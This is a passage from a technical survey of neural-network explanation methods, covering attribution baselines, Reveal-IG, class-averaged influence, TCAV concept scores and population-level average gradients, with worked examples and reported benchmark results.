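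Both explanations are correct. Comparing him with everyone shows why the model places his risk where it does in the population. Comparing him with older men is closer to what an epidemiologist would do, and it highlights something he could change.

### A fixed baseline, a matched group or the whole population

A fixed baseline works well if one input clearly represents the absence of what the model detects. It also makes explanations of different inputs easier to compare, since they all start from the same output. But a feature at its baseline value gets zero attribution, so a black baseline gives black pixels no attribution. Chen and colleagues found that dark pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs received little attribution with a black baseline and much more with 1,000 random training images as baselines. They found the same pattern with Integrated Gradients.

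The empty centre of a handwritten zero helps to distinguish it from other digits. A blank baseline is also empty there, so comparing the zero with it gives the centre no credit. Using other digits as references can reveal the centre's importance, because some of them have ink there.

Comparing an input with a matched group leaves out irrelevant comparisons. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest that the best baseline for a rejected loan applicant may be one that matches the applicant on everything they can't change, such as age. The explanation then assigns credit only to features the applicant could change. Chen and colleagues automate the choice by clustering people by age and sex and comparing each person with the closest cluster.

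Matching on a feature removes it from the explanation. In the earlier bank example, the model's weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. For a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the average value among the references. If all the references have the applicant's gender, gender's attribution is zero, and an auditor would see no sign of discrimination. Matching therefore works for advising an applicant but not for checking for bias on the matched feature.

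Chen and colleagues tested whether matched references gave better scores for older men. They replaced features in order of attribution and measured the change in the prediction, and the matched references did substantially better. But the replacement values were the averages for older men, so the test used the same comparison group as the matched references. The result shows that the scores reflect influence relative to that group, but not that it is the right group to compare with.

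If the input is compared with the whole population, the user doesn't have to pick a group, and the attributions explain how the prediction differs from the average. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend random baselines when no single one is compelling. However, common feature values tend to get little credit. Merrick and Taly adapt the moving-company example so that 90% of applicants are men and the model approves only men who can lift heavy weights. For an approved man, gender gets 0.05 and lifting ability gets 0.45, although the model treats the two features identically. This is because most rejected applicants are men who can't lift, and they differ from him only in lifting ability. If he is compared only with the women, none of whom can lift in this example, each feature gets 0.5.

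Averaging over a varied population can also hide effects with opposite signs. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, against 47 for temperature. Yet in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual references, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature. Its average was small because it raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others.

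They suggest grouping the references by the attributions they produce. They used this to explain why a model of whether people earn more than $50,000 made a surprisingly low prediction for a well-educated person. Education had an average attribution of −0.01 across the dataset, but across the groups it ranged from 0.08, for 28% of the references, to −0.47, for 2%. Reporting the groups separately shows this variation, but gives the user several explanations to interpret.

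References also need to be realistic. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction for a person with no capital gains, using references that drew each feature's value evenly from its possible range. Capital gains received an attribution of −0.79, and almost nothing else mattered. Over 90% of the people in the dataset have no capital gains either, but almost every artificial reference had some, so the explanation mostly compared this person with people of a kind that is rare in the data.

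### Reveal-IG: narrowing a distribution onto the input

Even with realistic references, unusual model behaviour on the line from a reference to the input can affect the scores. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, show this by moving a small bump in a function while keeping it far from the explained input. The Integrated Gradients scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to the input.

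The Reveal-IG method replaces the moving point with a distribution that gradually narrows onto the input. The bump still affected its scores, but less, because the wide early distributions average over a large region.

For images, each colour value of each pixel has its own Gaussian. All the Gaussians start with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which roughly matches the spread of colour values in the dataset after the usual rescaling. Each mean then moves to the value in the explained image, while the standard deviation shrinks to 0.25. At every stage, the method considers the average output,

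G(μ, σ) = E[f(z)], with each zᵢ drawn from N(μᵢ, σᵢ²).

The attribution of feature i is the part of the change in G that comes from its own mean and standard deviation:

aᵢ = ∫ (∂G/∂μᵢ) dμᵢ + ∫ (∂G/∂σᵢ) dσᵢ.

The derivative ∂G/∂μᵢ is the average gradient over the current Gaussian. Each stage therefore uses a distributional influence, like SmoothGrad's but centred on a moving point. The other term accounts for the narrowing of the Gaussian.

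The function f(x) = x², which has one feature, shows both terms. Its average over a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ is μ² + σ². For the input x = 1, Reveal-IG moves the mean from 0 to 1, which adds 1, and shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.25, which subtracts 0.9375. The attribution is therefore 0.0625. Expected Gradients, with references from the same starting Gaussian, gives exactly 0, because the output at x = 1 equals the average output of the references. Reveal-IG gives a slightly higher value because its attributions add up to the change in the average output, and the noise left at the end raises that average 0.0625 above the output for the exact input.

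Murphy and Shrestha tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They restored or removed pixels in order of attribution and recorded how the class score changed, ranking pixels first by the size of their attributions and then by positive attributions only. They also measured what share of the positive attribution fell inside the object. Finally, they correlated the total attribution of random sets of pixels with the change in the class score after removing them. Higher values are better on all of these measures.

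| Network and method | Ranking by size | Ranking by positive score | Share inside object | Correlation with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: plain gradient | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50: SmoothGrad | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50: Integrated Gradients | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50: Expected Gradients | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50: Reveal-IG | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
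| ViT-B/16: plain gradient | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| ViT-B/16: SmoothGrad | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| ViT-B/16: Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| ViT-B/16: Expected Gradients | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| ViT-B/16: Reveal-IG | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

Reveal-IG does best of these four methods on every measure, most clearly when the sign of the scores matters. Two other methods that change the path did slightly better than Reveal-IG on one measure each for ResNet-50. A correlation of 0.08 is very low, so even the best scores predict little about the effect of removing a random set of pixels.

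Expected Gradients did no better than Integrated Gradients overall, but it used only 50 draws from a pool of 100 images. Reveal-IG used 50 steps with 10 samples each, so part of its lead may come from more computation.

The scores depend heavily on the noise left at the end of the path. When Murphy and Shrestha reduced its standard deviation from 0.25 to 1/256, the ResNet-50 scores fell from 0.20 to 0.10 for ranking by size and from 0.23 to 0.12 for ranking by positive score, only a little above Expected Gradients. They found that 0.25 worked best across the same measures, so the main results may somewhat overstate the method's performance. They also did not test Expected Gradients with similar noise around the input, which would have helped separate the benefit of the new path from that of smoothing.

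For tabular data, Reveal-IG starts from the values of each feature in the dataset and gradually gives more weight to those close to the value being explained. It doesn't need the model's gradient, so it also works for decision trees. Murphy and Shrestha tested it on small neural networks that predict bicycle rentals, house prices and wine quality. The table shows how well the signs of the scores predicted changes in the output (higher is better) and how much the scores changed after a small change to the input (lower is better).

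| Method | Signs: bicycles | Signs: houses | Signs: wine | Instability: bicycles | Instability: houses | Instability: wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.59 | 30.1 | 80.6 | 21.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.13 | −0.39 | −0.66 | 13.1 | 38.8 | 7.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 2.23 | 1.37 | 6.4 | 13.9 | 5.5 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.64 | 2.13 | 1.12 | 38.4 | 28.1 | 18.8 |
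| KernelSHAP | 1.01 | 2.35 | 1.51 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.97 | 2.18 | 1.44 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.2 |

KernelSHAP predicted the direction of changes best on all three datasets, and Integrated Gradients was slightly ahead of Reveal-IG on houses. On houses and wine, replacing one feature at a time was better at finding features whose removal changed the prediction. Reveal-IG's clearest advantage is stability. Expected Gradients was much less stable, perhaps partly because it relied on 64 random references. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad had low sign scores, as expected, because they measure sensitivity and the test measures attribution.

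Reveal-IG takes about 1.1 seconds per image on ResNet-50, roughly seven times as long as Integrated Gradients. On the bicycle data it takes about 1.5 seconds, while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP take a few milliseconds.

The user also has to choose the family of distributions and how they narrow. Murphy and Shrestha tested only starting distributions based on the whole dataset, so their results don't show how the method would handle a contrastive question, such as why the model rejected one applicant but accepted others.

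Both versions also vary the features independently, which can change the total that the attributions add up to. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with f = x₁·x₂, where half the records are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so the average output is 0.5. Drawing each feature separately makes all four combinations equally common, including (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data. The average output falls to 0.25, and the attributions for the input (1, 1) then add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

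## Explaining a class by averaging over its inputs

A network may recognise thousands of different cats from much the same evidence. To look for this evidence, the user can set the distribution of interest to cover all inputs in a class instead of just one. The influence of each hidden unit is then the gradient of the class score with respect to that unit, averaged over these inputs. The user ranks the units from those that raise the class score most to those that lower it most.

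The average is informative only if the gradients are similar across the class. Gradients with respect to pixels usually aren't, because objects appear in different places in different images, but gradients with respect to units near the network's output can be.

### Choosing the inputs, the quantity and the layer

The user first decides which inputs belong to the class. Averaging influence over all inputs whose true label is "cat" shows how the network responds to cats, including those it misclassifies. Averaging over all inputs the network labels "cat" shows what drives that output, including when the label is wrong, so this choice suits an audit of the network's decisions. Averaging over only correctly classified cats shows what successful recognition depends on but leaves out every error.

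These choices can give quite different results. Suppose that class A of the running example, f = x₁·x₂, also contains the record (2, −1). Its score is −2, so the model wrongly assigns it to class B, and its gradient is (−1, 2). Averaging over all true members of class A gives influences of (⅓, 2), while averaging over only the correctly classified ones gives (1, 2). Averages can also be near zero when a class contains several distinct kinds of input, as with the iris flowers.

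The next choice is between an absolute quantity of interest, such as the "sports car" score, and a comparative one, such as the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score. A unit's influence on the comparative quantity is its influence on the first score minus its influence on the second. Suppose that, over pictures of sports cars, a wheel unit has influence 0.5 on "sports car" and 0.4 on "convertible", while a roof unit has 0.2 and −0.3. The wheel unit ranks first for the absolute quantity, but the roof unit ranks first for the comparative one, with 0.5 against 0.1.

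Leino and colleagues found this pattern in VGG16, where the top unit changed from one for wheels to one for hard roofs. They showed where a filter responds in a picture by measuring each pixel's influence on the filter and scaling the pixel by that influence. To explain a class, the user can select a filter by averaging over the class, then use a point mass at each picture to show where the filter responds.

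Whether the quantity is a raw score or a probability also affects the average. With two classes, a raw score s gives the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of s. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. An average based on probabilities therefore gives an input at p = 0.5 about 25 times the weight of one at p = 0.99 with the same raw-score gradient. Leino and colleagues used probabilities, so images that the network classified with near certainty had little effect on their averages.

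The last choice is the layer. If only a linear map and an added constant lie between the layer and the raw score, the gradient is the same for every input. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) points this out for a related method. The influences are then just the output weights, whichever inputs the user averages over. Units in early layers respond to particular places in the image. In a convolutional network, adding up the scores of all the units in a filter reduces this dependence on position.

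As with input features, the ranking depends on scale. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged but halves the unit's influence.

### Why averages over pixels carry little

Consider a network that detects a bright spot anywhere in an image of 100 pixels:

f = max(x₁, …, x₁₀₀).

Each image in the class has one pixel with value 1 and 99 with value 0, and the bright pixel is equally likely to be anywhere. For a single image, the gradient of the output is 1 at the bright pixel and 0 elsewhere. Averaged over the class, the gradient is 0.01 at every pixel, so all 100 pixels tie in the ranking.

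Now let the hidden unit z compute the maximum, so that the upper part of the network is g(z) = z. The derivative with respect to z is 1 for every image, so the class average is also 1.

The individual and class rankings give different results when pixels are removed. Setting the top-ranked pixel for an individual image to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. The top-ranked pixel for the class is the bright one in only 1% of images, so setting it to zero lowers the average output to 0.99. Setting z to zero lowers the output to 0 with either ranking.

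Averaging leaves even less if the network responds to a contrast. Let f be the largest increase from one pixel to the next along a row, and let each image contain one step from dark to bright, equally likely at every position. The gradient is −1 at the last dark pixel and +1 at the first bright one. Every pixel except those at the two ends is the last dark pixel as often as it is the first bright one, so its average gradient is zero.

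Averages over input features can still be useful when each feature has the same meaning in every input, as in a table with a column for income.

### Individual and class rankings on VGG16

Leino and colleagues ran this kind of removal test on images from five randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They used the units in VGG16's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units and receives information from the whole image. For each image, they ranked the units once by their influence on that image and once by their average influence over its class. They then set the units to zero in the order of each ranking and recorded how far the class score fell. They did the same with pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients.

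The class ranking worked almost as well as the individual rankings for the hidden units, but the gap was larger for the pixels. Leino and colleagues conclude that units with high average influence also contribute consistently across the images of the class.

The gap may also be small because the layers above the cut behave almost linearly. In that case, the gradient hardly depends on the input, and an average over any set of images gives a similar ranking. Ranking the units by their influence on the same class score over images of other classes would have tested this. The comparison with pixels also changes the measure as well as the position, since Integrated Gradients measures attribution and the score for hidden units measures influence. The results fit the bright-spot example, but they don't isolate position as the cause.

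### Experts built from a few units

If a few units matter throughout a class, they might be enough to recognise it. Leino and colleagues tested this by building "experts", which keep some units of the same VGG16 layer and set the rest to zero:

f_M(x) = g(M ∗ h(x)).

M contains a 1 for each unit to keep and a 0 for each unit to remove, and ∗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The expert only classifies whether an image belongs to one class, so every other label counts as "no".

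To choose the units, Leino and colleagues averaged each unit's influence on the class probability over the images of that class. They kept the α units with the most positive influence and the β units with the most negative influence. The negative units presumably help reject images of other classes, because their activity lowers the class's score. The researchers tried many combinations of α and β and chose the one with the highest recall, the share of the class's images that the expert recognises.

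They also built experts by ranking units by average activation instead of influence. The table shows the recall for five randomly chosen classes, with the averages added.

| Class | Original network | Influence expert | Activation expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |
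| Average | .46 | .81 | .57 |

Precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, was 1.0 in every case. The best influence experts kept less than a quarter of the units, and as few as 1% (about 41 units) were enough to match the original network's performance. Experts based on activation needed at least half the units to match it, and those with about 1% recognised no images.

One likely reason that removing units improves recognition is that the original network has to choose among 1,000 labels, so it misclassifies a chainsaw image whenever another label scores higher. Removing units that support the competing labels can correct the error. In that case, the higher recall comes partly from weakening those labels, and the remaining units are not necessarily everything the network has learned about chainsaws.

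The choice of α and β also favours the experts. The combinations Leino and colleagues tried include keeping all the units, so the best recall on the images used for the choice can't be lower than the original network's. They mention no separate images for making this choice, so the reported recalls may be too high. The comparison with activation is more convincing because the activation column also gives the best recall they found.

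The experiment covers five classes, one network and one layer. Setting thousands of units to zero also produces activation patterns that the upper layers never received during training. Influence isn't necessarily the best way to choose units for recognition, since conductance did better overall when Dhamdhere and colleagues selected filters for sets of ImageNet classes.

The experiment supports ranking units by influence rather than by activation, but it doesn't show that the class is the best distribution of interest, because all the influence experts used the average over their own class. Averaging over the whole dataset, with the same class probability as the quantity of interest, might have selected much the same units.

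### Using experts to reduce bias

Later that year, in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) applied experts to classifiers that predict the more common of two classes too often. They defined this bias as the share of inputs that the classifier assigns to the more common class minus the share that belongs to it.

Leino, Black and colleagues trace part of the bias to weak features, which predict the label only slightly. With too little training data, gradient descent gives these features too much weight. If more of them point towards one class than the other, their combined effect tilts the predictions towards that class. An expert removes the weak features by keeping only those with the most positive and most negative influence. Leino, Black and colleagues chose how many of each to keep by minimizing the bias without lowering accuracy on the training data.

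Two of their ten tests used deep networks, and the other eight used logistic regression, a linear classifier. The table shows both deep networks and four of the linear models, with all values in percent.

| Test | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and frogs from CIFAR-10 (deep) | 1.8 | 0.4 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| "Attractive" label for CelebA faces (deep) | 7.7 | 0.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
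| Prostate data | 47.3 | 10.0 | 52.7 | 90.2 |
| Smokers data | 47.4 | 8.0 | 50.0 | 59.0 |
| Colon data | 23.1 | 22.6 | 58.5 | 58.7 |
| Synthetic data | 24.1 | 23.6 | 74.9 | 74.8 |

Experts reduced the bias in nine of the ten tests, though sometimes only slightly. The largest reductions were in models that were barely better than guessing. On the synthetic data, a standard penalty on large weights reduced the bias much further, to 5.7%, but accuracy fell to 71.4%.

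These results suggest that removing units with little influence can be useful, but they don't show which inputs to average over. Leino, Black and colleagues cut the networks just before the final layer, where the influences on the raw score are the output weights, so any distribution of interest would have produced the same ranking.

### TCAV: measuring the effect of a concept

A ranking identifies influential units but does not show what they respond to. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a concept people already understand, such as stripes, and test whether it affects the prediction of a class, such as zebras. They call their method Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

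The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and records the activations they produce at a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped examples. For an input x, the sensitivity to the concept is

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v,

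the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move in the direction of v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive.

If the user averages S(x) instead of counting its signs, the result is a combination of class-conditional influences:

E[S(x)] = Σⱼ vⱼ · χⱼ.

Kim and colleagues note that a score could account for the size of the sensitivities. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) defines such a score, magnitude TCAV, as the average of S(x) over the inputs that the network assigns to the class. Kim and colleagues instead use the inputs that carry the class label.

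A class of ten inputs shows how the two scores differ.

| Sensitivities of the ten inputs | Average | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Nine at 0.1, one at −5 | −0.41 | 0.9 |
| Five at 2, five at −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All −2 | −2 | 0 |

TCAV gives the highest possible score to a tiny effect if the effect is always positive. A single extreme input reverses the sign of the average in the second row but doesn't affect the TCAV score. TCAV also distinguishes effects that cancel from no effect, which the average can't do. But it gives a concept that has no effect the same score as one that strongly lowers the class score. TCAV and the average use the same gradients, so reporting both takes almost no extra computation.

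TCAV fails linear agreement because it gives every positive coefficient in a linear model a score of 1. It satisfies the other two axioms for input features. The score depends only on derivatives at inputs from P, and the score over a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of the scores over each distribution.

### What Kim and colleagues found

In two image classifiers, TCAV linked red to fire engines and stripes to zebras, as expected. It also linked the concept "female" to aprons, although the networks had never been trained to recognise gender. For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested. This is consistent with earlier images of what a network had learned to recognise as a dumbbell, which included an arm.

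To check the scores against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where it could do well only by using the picture. TCAV scores closely followed these results. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, while for cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied on the picture more.

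They also showed saliency maps for two of the networks to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption were. People picked the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. This is good evidence that people struggle to draw conclusions about a class from a few individual maps, but weaker evidence against averaging gradients over a class, because the participants had to average by eye. The captions were always in the same place, so a numerical average over that area would have been a closer comparison.

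A class-level score can help explain a network's errors. One network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease. A doctor shown this result said she would want the model to give the sign less importance for mild cases. Averaging over only the correctly graded patients would have left out the errors the researchers wanted to explain.

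### How stable concept scores are

A different set of random pictures gives a different concept vector. Kim and colleagues therefore typically train the vector 500 times and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This removes many meaningless concepts, but a significant score isn't necessarily important. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.34, an average of 0.55 over 500 runs is more than three standard errors from 0.5.

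According to *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026), if a concept has no real effect on the class score for an input, its estimated sensitivity is a small random number around zero, positive half the time. Using more example pictures brings the estimate closer to zero, but its sign stays just as random. Averaging over several concept vectors helps, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) also describes, but splitting a fixed set of examples between the vectors makes each one noisier.

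Schnoor and colleagues replace the count with a smooth score. They divide each sensitivity S by its standard error τ and compute

Φ(S/τ),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. Under their assumptions, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. They recommend using all the examples to train one vector and estimating τ separately for each input.

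For a concept with no effect, though, the smooth score is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 in the model, so collecting more examples doesn't bring it closer to 0.5. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for a single sign. The average sensitivity is more reliable here because its error shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. This is a reason to report the average alongside any score based on signs for borderline concepts.

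The method for finding the vector can matter even more. Aslam and colleagues tested how neckties affect the "not blond" score of a network trained on CelebA faces. At one late layer, vectors from a support vector machine, a linear classifier, gave an average TCAV score of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.34. Using the vector obtained by taking the average activation with a necktie minus the average without one gave 1.00 every time. At the following pooling layer, where the gradient is the same for every input, both methods gave 1.00.

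A stable score can still measure something other than the intended concept. The difference between two averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of pictures, and people who wear neckties differ from other people in many ways. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), one of the main weaknesses of concept vectors is that a concept's score includes the contribution of other concepts correlated with it. The problem of position can also return, since *Explaining Explainability* (2024) finds that a concept vector can depend on where in the image the concept appears.

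### Class averages in recent practice

Researchers now often average attributions rather than influences over a class. *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) uses Integrated Gradients in a version of TCAV because a plain gradient describes the model only very near an input. This changes what the score means, since it then depends on a baseline as well as on the class.

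Class averages over input features are common where each feature has the same position in every input. Mostafa, Massoud and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets*, trained a network to detect cancer from RNA in blood samples. The network arranges the genes into an image, but each gene keeps its place in every sample, which avoids the problem with moving objects. They averaged the absolute Integrated Gradients scores for each gene and compared the classes. The genes *PFKM*, *RASGRP2* and *SMAD4* stood out for cancer, while *P2RY10*, *TP63* and *NFE2L2* stood out for healthy samples.

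The scores have no sign, so they don't show whether high activity of a gene raises or lowers the cancer score. The results also depended on which genes the network received. When Mostafa and colleagues reduced the input from 4,000 genes to a panel of 622, accuracy in identifying the type of cancer rose from 80.7% to 92.0%, and different genes had the highest scores. Such a class average describes how one trained model uses its inputs. It can suggest genes to investigate, but a high score isn't evidence that a gene plays a part in the disease.

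*Teaching Neural Decoders with Language* (Wen, Song and colleagues, 2026) averages Integrated Gradients over recordings of brain activity. The paper's networks match each recording to a written description of a class, such as an imagined finger movement, and the averages show which parts of the signal and which words contribute to the match. The recordings came from the training set, which the networks had already learned to fit. Learning how a network handles new members of a class requires averaging over inputs not used in training.

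## Explaining the model over the whole input population

Leino and colleagues suggest averaging influence over all the images in a dataset to find hidden units that are influential in general. The scores then depend on how common each kind of input is. Opposite effects can also cancel, so a feature that affects the output at every input can still score zero.

### What the average predicts

A feature's influence over the population is E[∂f/∂xᵢ], the rate at which the average output changes when feature i is raised by the same small amount in every record. For example, if f predicts default risk for a bank and P covers all its borrowers, the influence of the interest rate is how fast the average predicted risk would rise if every borrower's rate went up by the same small amount.

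Individual records can behave quite differently from the average. In the running example, f = x₁·x₂, raising x₁ by 0.1 in all four records changes the outputs from 1, 3, −1 and −3 to 1.1, 3.1, −1.1 and −3.1. Every output changes but their average stays at zero, so the influence of 0 is correct for the average output but wrong for each record.

### How class proportions enter the score

The influence of x₁ is 1 over class A and −1 over class B. If class A makes up a share w of the population, distribution linearity gives x₁ an influence of

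w · 1 + (1 − w) · (−1) = 2w − 1.

This is 0 when the classes are equally common, 0.5 when class A is three quarters of the data, and −0.5 when it is one quarter. The model is the same in all three cases. The influence of x₂ is 2 in both classes, so it stays at 2 for any mixture.

Class proportions in a dataset often differ from those where the network is used. A developer may train a diagnostic network on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, although only 2% of a clinic's patients have the disease. Influence averaged over the training set then describes a different population from the clinic's patients. To correct this, the user can average influence within each class and weight the results by the clinic's proportions. Publishing the class averages also lets readers calculate the influence for their own population.

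When there are many classes, each has little weight in the population average. Suppose a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes, and the user averages influence on the "cat" score over all inputs. A hidden unit has influence 5 on images of cats and −0.01 on all others. Its population influence is 0.001 · 5 − 0.999 · 0.01, or about −0.005. This average is negative because so few images show cats, even though the unit strongly supports "cat" on those that do.

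The user could instead explain the score of whichever class the network predicts for each input. In the running example, this score is x₁x₂ for class A and −x₁x₂ for class B. Its gradients at the four records are (1, 1), (1, 3), (1, −1) and (1, −3), which average to (1, 0) instead of (0, 2). The effects of x₁ no longer cancel, but those of x₂ now do. This is because raising x₁ strengthens the model's prediction for every record, whereas raising x₂ pushes every record towards class A, which strengthens predictions of A and weakens predictions of B.

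### Averaging attributions over the population

Attributions can cancel even when gradients don't. In the running example, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) attributes half of the output to each feature.

| Record | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | (−1.5, −1.5) |
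| Average | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |

The gradient for x₂ is positive at every record and averages 2. The attributions for x₂ are negative in class B, where x₂ is below its baseline, so they cancel the positive attributions in class A when averaged. Someone who saw only the averaged attributions might conclude that neither feature matters, although they are the model's only inputs.

The problem is worse for linear models. If the baseline is the average record, the records' differences from it average to zero, so every feature gets an average attribution of zero whatever its weight. Averaging absolute attributions avoids this and gives both features a score of 1 in the running example. But it removes the direction of the effect, and the equal scores don't show that the output is usually more sensitive to x₂.

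### The average gradient as a regression slope

If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the average gradient equals the slopes of a linear regression of the network's output on its inputs. This is a consequence of Stein's lemma, the same identity that links SmoothGrad to C-LIME. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, derive it for a single feature X with mean μ, variance σ² and density p:

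E[g′(X)] = ∫ g′(x) p(x) dx = −∫ g(x) p′(x) dx = (1/σ²) · ∫ g(x)(x − μ) p(x) dx.

The second step is integration by parts. The boundary term vanishes as long as g grows more slowly than the Gaussian density shrinks. The third step uses p′(x) = −(x − μ)p(x)/σ². The last integral is the covariance of X and g(X), and a covariance divided by the variance of X is the slope of the least-squares line. (The last line of the printed derivation lacks a bracket, so 1/σ² multiplies only one of its two terms.)

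The same steps work for several features, with the covariance matrix Σ in place of σ²:

E[∇f(X)] = Σ⁻¹ · Cov(X, f(X)).

The right-hand side is the slope vector of the regression. To check the equation on the running example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussians with the same means (2 and 0) and variances (both 1) as in the four records. The covariance of the output with x₁ is 0 and with x₂ is 2, so the slopes are (0, 2), the same as the average gradient.

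When inputs are skewed, the average gradient can differ from the slope of a linear regression. If f = x² and x follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, as a waiting time might, the average gradient is 2 but the regression slope is 4. The regression gives more weight to the long tail, where the function is steepest.

The link also no longer holds if one feature is an exact copy of another. Σ then has no inverse, so the regression has no unique way to divide the slope between the two. The gradients are still defined, but they depend on how the model behaves away from the data. For example, the models x₁ and −4x₁ + 5x₂ agree whenever x₁ = x₂ but have different gradients.

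Econometricians estimate the same average and call it the "average derivative". For them, f is usually an unknown relationship in the world, such as how household spending depends on income. In distributional influence, f is the trained network itself. Influence averaged over a fixed set of records can therefore be exact for the network even if the network does not accurately represent relationships in the world.

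Statisticians also use a closely related quantity, the average marginal effect. A marginal effect is either the derivative of a prediction with respect to a feature or the change in the prediction when the feature increases by a set amount. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) reviews both versions. Averaging the derivative over a dataset gives the population influence when the quantity of interest is the prediction.

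Researchers sometimes compute the marginal effect at the average record instead of averaging it over all records. This is equivalent to using an input distribution that puts all its weight on the average record. The two results can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier gives the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a single feature s, with half the records at s = −4 and half at s = 4. The derivative is about 0.018 at every record, so the average marginal effect is also about 0.018. At the average record, s = 0, the derivative is 0.25, but no actual record has s = 0.

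Scholbeck and colleagues recommend the version that uses a set increase because people tend to read a derivative as the effect of a one-unit change. In one of their illustrations, the error from this reading is almost as large as the actual change in the prediction. But larger steps can move a record outside the range of the training data, and positive and negative effects can still cancel. In the running example, raising x₁ by one unit changes the output by x₂, which averages to zero.

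### Splitting the population into subgroups

The user can prevent opposite effects from cancelling by dividing the population into groups with similar effects and reporting an average for each. Scholbeck and colleagues compute the marginal effect for every record. They then fit a decision tree, which splits the records by feature values so that the effects within each group vary as little as possible.

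They applied this to a model that predicts the median house value in each district of Boston, and computed the effect of adding one room to the average home. Across all districts, the effect averaged $5,430, with a standard deviation equal to 68% of the average. The tree split the districts into four groups. In one group of 113 districts, where homes averaged at most 6.4 rooms and relatively few residents were poor, the effect averaged $6,790, with a standard deviation equal to 31% of that average.

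Scholbeck and colleagues also suggest a confidence interval for each group's average. For these 113 districts, a 95% interval would be about $6,400 to $7,200. But the tree forms the groups using the same effects that go into the interval, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. They acknowledge that small changes to the data can also produce a very different tree.

In the running example, a tree for x₁ would split the records at x₂ = 0. The derivative with respect to x₁ is constant within each group, at 1 in one and −1 in the other. This split does not reduce the variation in the derivative with respect to x₂, which takes the values 1 and 3 in both groups. A tree for x₂ would instead split at x₁ = 2. A user with many features may therefore need a different set of groups for each feature, and loses the single ranking that made the population average convenient.

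Known groups, such as classes or hospitals, are easier to interpret and don't depend on a tree. But opposite effects can still cancel within them, as in the class that combines setosa and virginica flowers.

### Reporting the spread beside the mean

A remedy that takes less computation is to report the standard deviation of the gradients alongside their average. Kucherenko and Iooss describe an early version, which Morris developed to find unimportant inputs in engineering models. It changes one input at a time at random points and records the mean and standard deviation of the effects. A large standard deviation means that the input's effect is nonlinear or depends on other inputs.

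Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, show why the mean alone is misleading. Their example is

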